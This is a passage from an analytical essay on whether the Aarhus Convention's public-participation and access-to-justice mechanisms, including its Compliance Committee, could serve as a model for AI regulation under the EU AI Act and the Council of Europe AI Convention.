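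### Why model releases do not fit

The procedure does not work when a company decides to release a general-purpose model. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission about the most powerful models but does not need a permit, so no authority has a draft decision for people to comment on. China requires many public chatbots to go through a regulator before launch, but most countries have no such step.

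It is also unclear whom the authority would notify. A factory has neighbours, and the welfare system has claimants, but a general-purpose model may affect people in every country. The convention forbids discrimination by nationality or residence, so copying it literally would give all of them the same right to comment. The file would also be less informative, because an engineer can estimate a boiler's emissions from its design, while a model's effects depend on uses its developer may not foresee.

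Consultation just before release would come too late, because the developer has already chosen the model's purpose, training data and safety limits. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems. Only 4% said they had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Developers mostly consulted outsiders by letting them test prototypes or try out the product. None of the ten people interviewed for the paper had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or others it would affect. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample came largely from a paid survey platform and was not limited to makers of general-purpose models.

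Frequent updates are perhaps the hardest problem. Developers may change a model several times a year, and a month's consultation on each version would leave little time between consultations. The Compliance Committee's test could exempt minor corrections. But the test depends on what a change could do, and developers often cannot predict which abilities further training will produce. If regulators applied the test strictly, it would cover almost every substantial training run.

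Legislators could require a permit for the most dangerous models, which would give the public a decision to comment on. Without such a permit, participation fits better at the level of Articles 7 and 8, where authorities decide which risks developers must assess and what precautions they must take. These rules apply to many models and change less often than the models themselves.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

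The EU tried this kind of participation when it drew up its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office invited developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and presented the final code in July 2025.

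The process did fairly well when measured against Article 8. The experts published drafts, set deadlines and revised the text after receiving comments, but some of the deadlines were short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which the Compliance Committee had considered too short for Ireland's energy plan. In this case, however, they had two further rounds of comments.

Many people took part, but their access was unequal. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants relied mainly on written comments and large online meetings. The AI Act itself treated the two groups differently, letting the AI Office invite developers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society and others could "support the process". Additional meetings with developers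 made practical sense because they would have to apply the code and knew most about their own models, although they also had the most to gain from weaker rules.

Civil society groups objected when the third draft of the code moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to a list of optional ones. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process, and copyright holders said the final text had ignored their main concerns. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but said the final version, though better than earlier drafts, could still slow down AI in Europe.

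It would be better to judge the drafters by whether they publicly explained why they accepted or rejected the main arguments, as Article 6 requires for permits, because complaints from both sides do not show that the result was balanced. An explanation of the discrimination change, for example, would let outsiders judge whether the drafters had a good reason for it or had simply given way to the developers.

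### Delay, capture and expertise

Companies and officials often object that participation takes too long. This objection is weak in the welfare agency's case, because six weeks is a small part of a contract that may run for years, and a bad system can do far more harm than the delay. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Consultation might not have prevented this, but it would have given critics a chance to raise the problem before the state began using the system. The objection is stronger against consulting on each model update, particularly when the update fixes a security flaw. An AI law could let developers make urgent repairs first and explain them afterwards.

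Organised interests can also dominate a consultation, since companies can pay staff to attend every meeting and most citizens cannot. Silk and Martins criticise the Commission's recent "strategic dialogues" on industrial policy, many of which it held in private and in which industry had the strongest voice. Authorities could publish all submissions, offer every group the same access to the drafters and pay public-interest organisations for their time.

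Choosing participants by lot is another answer, but it does not ensure that a government will act on their proposals. France asked 150 randomly selected citizens to propose climate measures in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to put forward their 149 proposals "without filter", but according to Silk and Martins only 10% went through in that form.

The objection that the public lacks expertise is strongest for questions such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few people can judge the tests, and publishing the details could be dangerous. Specialists should make that assessment, although the public can still comment on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. In the welfare example, claimants have knowledge that engineers lack. Someone whose income changes every month can explain why those changes are not a sign of fraud without understanding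 machine learning.

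## Access to justice and the Compliance Committee

Article 9, the convention's access-to-justice pillar, sets out who can go to court and on what terms. The Compliance Committee examines complaints that a Party has broken this or any other part of the convention. Some AI laws now let people complain to national authorities, but the Council of Europe's AI Convention has no comparable committee.

### The right to go to court

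Anyone can seek a review if an authority refuses or ignores their request for information. The public concerned can also challenge the content of a permit decision under Article 6 and the way the authority reached it. Environmental organisations qualify automatically, but individuals must have a sufficient interest in the decision or, in some countries, show that it impairs one of their rights.

Article 9(3) is broader and lets members of the public challenge acts and omissions that break national environmental law, including those of private companies, but only if they meet any criteria that national law sets. A government could use this condition to exclude almost everyone. The committee, quoted in *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* (Hadjiyianni, 2026), says a Party does not have to let everybody challenge every decision, but its criteria must not bar all or almost all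 environmental organisations.

The convention requires procedures to be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive, and to offer effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate. In Bulgaria, non-governmental organisations had to pay more than five times as much as sole traders or public authorities for a final appeal. The committee found this unfair, according to a draft decision attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*.

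### How a complaint proceeds

Governments created the Compliance Committee in 2002 through Decision I/7. The Meeting of the Parties elects its nine members, who are mostly lawyers. They work unpaid and in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their countries.

Most cases start with a communication from the public, although a Party can report another Party or itself, and the convention's secretariat can refer a case. Members of the public can send a communication for free, and they do not have to live in the country concerned or show personal harm.

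The committee first decides whether the communication is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the convention's scope. It also considers whether the complainant could have used a domestic remedy, but it may go ahead if that remedy would be too slow or plainly ineffective.

The government then has up to five months to reply. The committee usually hears both sides, sends them its draft findings for comment and adopts a final version. If it finds a breach, it recommends changes, often to legislation. It cannot cancel a permit or award compensation.

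The committee's findings are not legally binding on their own, but they gain weight when the Meeting of the Parties endorses them. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that this is because endorsed findings represent an agreement among the Parties on how to interpret the treaty. The European Commission has called endorsed findings binding. After endorsement, the government reports on its progress, and the committee tells the next meeting whether the breach continues.

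The Meeting of the Parties can declare a Party in breach, issue a caution or suspend the Party's special rights and privileges under the convention. It cannot impose fines. Bulgaria has been under a caution since 2017 because it denies that it must let the public challenge certain land-use plans and permits. The draft decision for the 2025 meeting kept that caution and threatened a second one from January 2028. In 2021 the Parties decided to suspend the privileges of Belarus, which had closed the environmental organisation Ecohome. Belarus withdrew from the convention the following year, and its citizens lost the treaty's protection.

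### The case against the EU

In 2008 ClientEarth, an organisation of environmental lawyers, complained that the EU gave the public almost no way to challenge the decisions of its institutions. A person who wants the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to someone else must usually show "individual concern". Since the 1963 Plaumann judgment, the EU Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that the decision must affect the applicant differently from everyone else. Environmental organisations almost never pass this test, because pollution tends to affect many people in the same way. The rule is an extreme example of the problem that led Smuha to environmental law.

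The EU had created another route in its 2006 Aarhus Regulation. An environmental organisation could ask an EU institution to review its own decision, and could go to court if dissatisfied with the reply. However, this review covered only measures of "individual scope", such as permission for one company to sell a product. Hadjiyianni reports that the Commission found about 80% of the requests it received up to 2020 wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them for this reason.

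The committee warned in 2011 that the courts' approach would put the EU in breach unless internal review made up for it. It then waited for related cases to go through the EU courts, and in March 2017 it found a breach. At the Meeting of the Parties that year, the EU wanted the other Parties only to "take note" of the findings. The Parties could not agree and postponed the decision for four years.

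The delay gave the EU time to change its law, and the committee influenced the result. In 2020 the Commission proposed extending internal review to general measures, except those that needed further implementing measures. The committee criticised this exception, and legislators removed it. The reform took effect in October 2021, and the Parties endorsed the findings the same month, almost 13 years after the complaint.

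Organisations quickly used their new rights. The Commission received 48 requests for review under the old rules, which had applied since 2007, and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025. Of the first 43, 39 concerned pesticides, energy or climate. Since April 2023, individuals can also apply if a measure affects their rights, as can groups of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states. By October 2025, nobody had used either option.

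The reform has changed the reasons the Commission gives more than the outcomes it reaches. It now rejects a larger share of requests on their merits, so it has to explain how it used the scientific evidence. But the Commission still reviews its own measures, and no request under the old rules led it to amend or withdraw one. Hadjiyianni expects the new rules to have a similarly limited effect. An organisation that then goes to court can challenge only the Commission's reply, and the judges look only for a manifest error.

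The EU also sought delay in a second case. In March 2021 the committee found that the public could not challenge the Commission's approval of state subsidies that might break environmental law. Under pressure from the EU, the Parties put off endorsing the finding until 2025. In May 2025 the Commission introduced a review procedure for subsidies, but it expects the procedure to cover only 12 to 18 decisions a year.

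### Caseload and repeated breaches

The committee numbers communications in a single series, and a 2022 communication about Britain's free trade agreements is number 194. Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* reports that the committee has declared 35% of communications inadmissible or closed them without findings. This is unsurprising for a free procedure that is open to everyone, but these cases still take unpaid members' time.

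Complainants wait a long time for an answer. In 2025 the committee adopted findings on complaints from 2020 about Spain and the Netherlands, from 2018 about Bulgaria and from 2017 about the United Kingdom. By then, a project that people wanted to stop could have been operating for years.

Some governments also leave a breach uncorrected for years after the committee finds it. In England and Wales, the losing side in a lawsuit normally pays the winner's costs, so residents who challenge a road may have to pay the government's lawyers as well as their own. The committee found in 2010 that this made environmental cases prohibitively expensive. In 2013 the government capped what losing claimants pay, normally at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, but since 2017 judges have been able to raise the caps. The committee was still pursuing the matter in 2025. Its findings led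 to a real improvement, but neither the committee nor the Meeting of the Parties could make the government comply fully.

### The dispute of November 2025

In October 2025, the committee adopted its finding on the EU Withdrawal Bill, which concerned the lack of public consultation on draft legislation. The Meeting of the Parties opened in Geneva a few weeks later. The EU and its member states argued that governments had too little time to work out how such complex findings affected the interpretation of the convention. Their draft position paper proposed that the Parties consider only findings received at least nine or twelve months before a meeting. At the meeting, the EU asked to postpone the recent findings to an extraordinary session in 2026. The United Kingdom wanted to postpone all findings until the next regular meeting, in 2029.

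The governments had a reasonable case for a longer review period, because an endorsed finding affects every Party and the EU's 27 members have to agree on a common position. That case was weaker as a reason to postpone findings that had met the existing deadlines. The United Kingdom also had little basis for claiming surprise, since it had been defending the Withdrawal Bill case for eight years and had seen the draft findings.

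The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the governments, "We have played by your rules." Another member, Eleanor Sharpston, said that they could change the rules for the future but could not "retrofit them". According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the EU then changed its position, but the United Kingdom maintained that endorsement would amount to "constitutional upheaval". Because the Parties almost always decide by consensus, they postponed the decision on the United Kingdom and adopted the others. Day notes in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that the UK government had also refused to endorse the findings on legal costs.

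Governments also clashed with the committee over its membership. The Commission nominated an official from its legal service, arguing that the Commission was an independent guardian of EU law and not comparable to a national government. Ryall, Norway and Switzerland objected that the committee had never included serving members of an executive, and an earlier member had resigned on taking a permanent government post. The objection was sound, because EU staff rules require officials to act solely in the EU's interests and the committee regularly judges the EU. After Ryall threatened to resign, the Commission accepted a compromise candidate.

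A shortage of money may be a greater threat than either dispute. Only about $20,000 was available for the convention's work in 2026, according to the Council of the European Union, but the Parties accepted an EU proposal to keep contributions voluntary. The secretariat warned that it might have to stop supporting some activities, starting with the rapid response mechanism for people who face persecution or harassment for using their rights under the convention. The Parties set up this mechanism in 2021 under a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, Michel Forst, who can contact governments privately, publicise a case or order protection measures. They re-elected him in Geneva by 41 votes to 1. By mid-2026 he was handling more than 100 complaints, according to Martins in *Aarhus Convention*.

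### Events in 2026

In April 2026 the committee asked the United Kingdom how it planned to correct its breaches. The government refused to submit an action plan because the Meeting of the Parties had not endorsed the draft decision. This reasoning is circular, because the government's own objection had prevented the endorsement. Landmark Chambers doubts that the argument will work after the next meeting.

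The committee has also been looking for ways to reduce its workload. One suggestion is a short procedure for deciding whether complaints are admissible, which could save time with little downside. The chair has also proposed that the committee do less checking of whether governments carry out decisions against them. This is riskier, because governments already find it easy to leave a breach uncorrected.

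A wider review has also begun. The Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026) records that in June the Parties discussed a survey of their experience with the committee. The EU expressed strong support for an independent committee, but it also backed a British suggestion that the Parties might revise earlier decisions, including Decision I/7. A revision could sensibly give governments more time to read findings, but it could also limit who can complain and what the committee can examine. Martins, who writes for the European Environmental Bureau, accuses governments of withholding money to weaken the convention. The shortage is clear, but the motive is harder to prove because other UN bodies are short of money too.

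### Complaints and lawsuits under AI law

Under Smuha's proposal, any member of society could challenge a public decision on AI if the authority had skipped the impact assessment, excluded the public or broken the law on AI. This is broader than Article 9 of the convention, which lets Parties set criteria for who may bring a challenge. Smuha overstates the article when she describes the convention as already giving all members of society such a right in environmental matters.

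Legislators could instead copy the convention's automatic standing for organisations, but they would have to decide which ones qualify. Environmental organisations are fairly easy to recognise. For AI, the list might include trade unions, patients' groups, anti-discrimination bodies and digital rights campaigners, each with a good claim only in some cases. A law could let an organisation sue over any system that affects the interest named in the organisation's governing documents.

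The AI Act provides weaker access to justice than the Aarhus Convention. Smuha criticised the 2021 draft for giving neither citizens nor organisations a right to complain to the national authority. The final act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Like a communication to the Compliance Committee, the complaint does not have to show personal harm. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the act does not entitle the complainant to a reasoned decision or to court review if the authority fails to act. For general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises, the act gives a formal right of complaint only to companies that build products on them.

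The act also allows some collective lawsuits by bringing its rules under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. Approved organisations can ask a court to stop a company's breach without having a mandate from any consumer or proving that anyone lost money. To obtain compensation, they generally have to identify who should receive it. The directive protects only consumers in their dealings with traders, so it would not help the claimants whom a city's welfare agency scores for fraud.

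People grouped only by an algorithm are even harder to protect. An advertising system might categorise people as "likely to respond to gambling offers". They have nothing visible in common and probably do not know that the category exists. If the company built the model from anonymised data, data protection law may not cover the people it harms, because that law protects identifiable individuals. If the system ranks job applicants, consumer law does not apply either. The AI Act recognises that systems can harm "groups of persons", but gives these groups no way to claim compensation.

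Automatic standing would solve part of this problem. An anti-discrimination organisation could ask a court to stop an unlawful ranking system without first finding anyone the system had ranked. The EU Court of Justice accepted something similar for data protection in 2022, when it ruled that national law may let a consumer association sue Meta without a mandate from any user. Compensation would remain difficult, because a court would need to know who belonged to the group and what each member had lost.

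### The AI Convention

Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Convention require each Party to provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, give affected people enough information to contest decisions, and let them complain to a competent national authority. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that each Party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance. Article 19 calls on governments to discuss important questions about AI with the public, but only "as appropriate".

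The public cannot complain to any international body under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Governments will report to a Conference of the Parties, which can hold public hearings but consists of their own official representatives (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). People in Council of Europe states can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but they must usually be victims of a violation themselves. In 2024 the court relaxed this rule for associations in climate cases because of the special features of climate change, so the ruling does not automatically extend to AI.

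The treaty is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three member-state ratifications are still missing. Since no EU country has signed separately, these will probably have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

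Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take other measures. Norway has chosen to apply them directly and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU will rely on the AI Act. Stoyanova finds that the negotiators lowered protection by covering companies only indirectly.

### American and Chinese developers

A new committee for AI would have no power over states that did not join. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, neither of which is a party to the Aarhus Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified the AI Convention, and China has not signed it.

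Even if both countries joined, the committee would judge governments, not companies, so it could not order OpenAI or DeepSeek to withdraw a model. But it could examine whether a government had enforced its own law and had let the public challenge any failure to enforce it. This would still be useful in Europe, because the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. If the Commission ignored evidence that an American model broke the act, an organisation could complain to the committee about the Commission. The committee would still be unable to review decisions that affect only people outside Europe.

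Slowness would be a further difficulty. If an AI committee took as long as the Aarhus committee did over the complaints it decided in 2025, its report on a model released in 2026 would appear between 2031 and 2034, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. The committee would do better to examine rules that last longer, such as those on who can sue, what a lawsuit costs and which documents an authority may keep secret.
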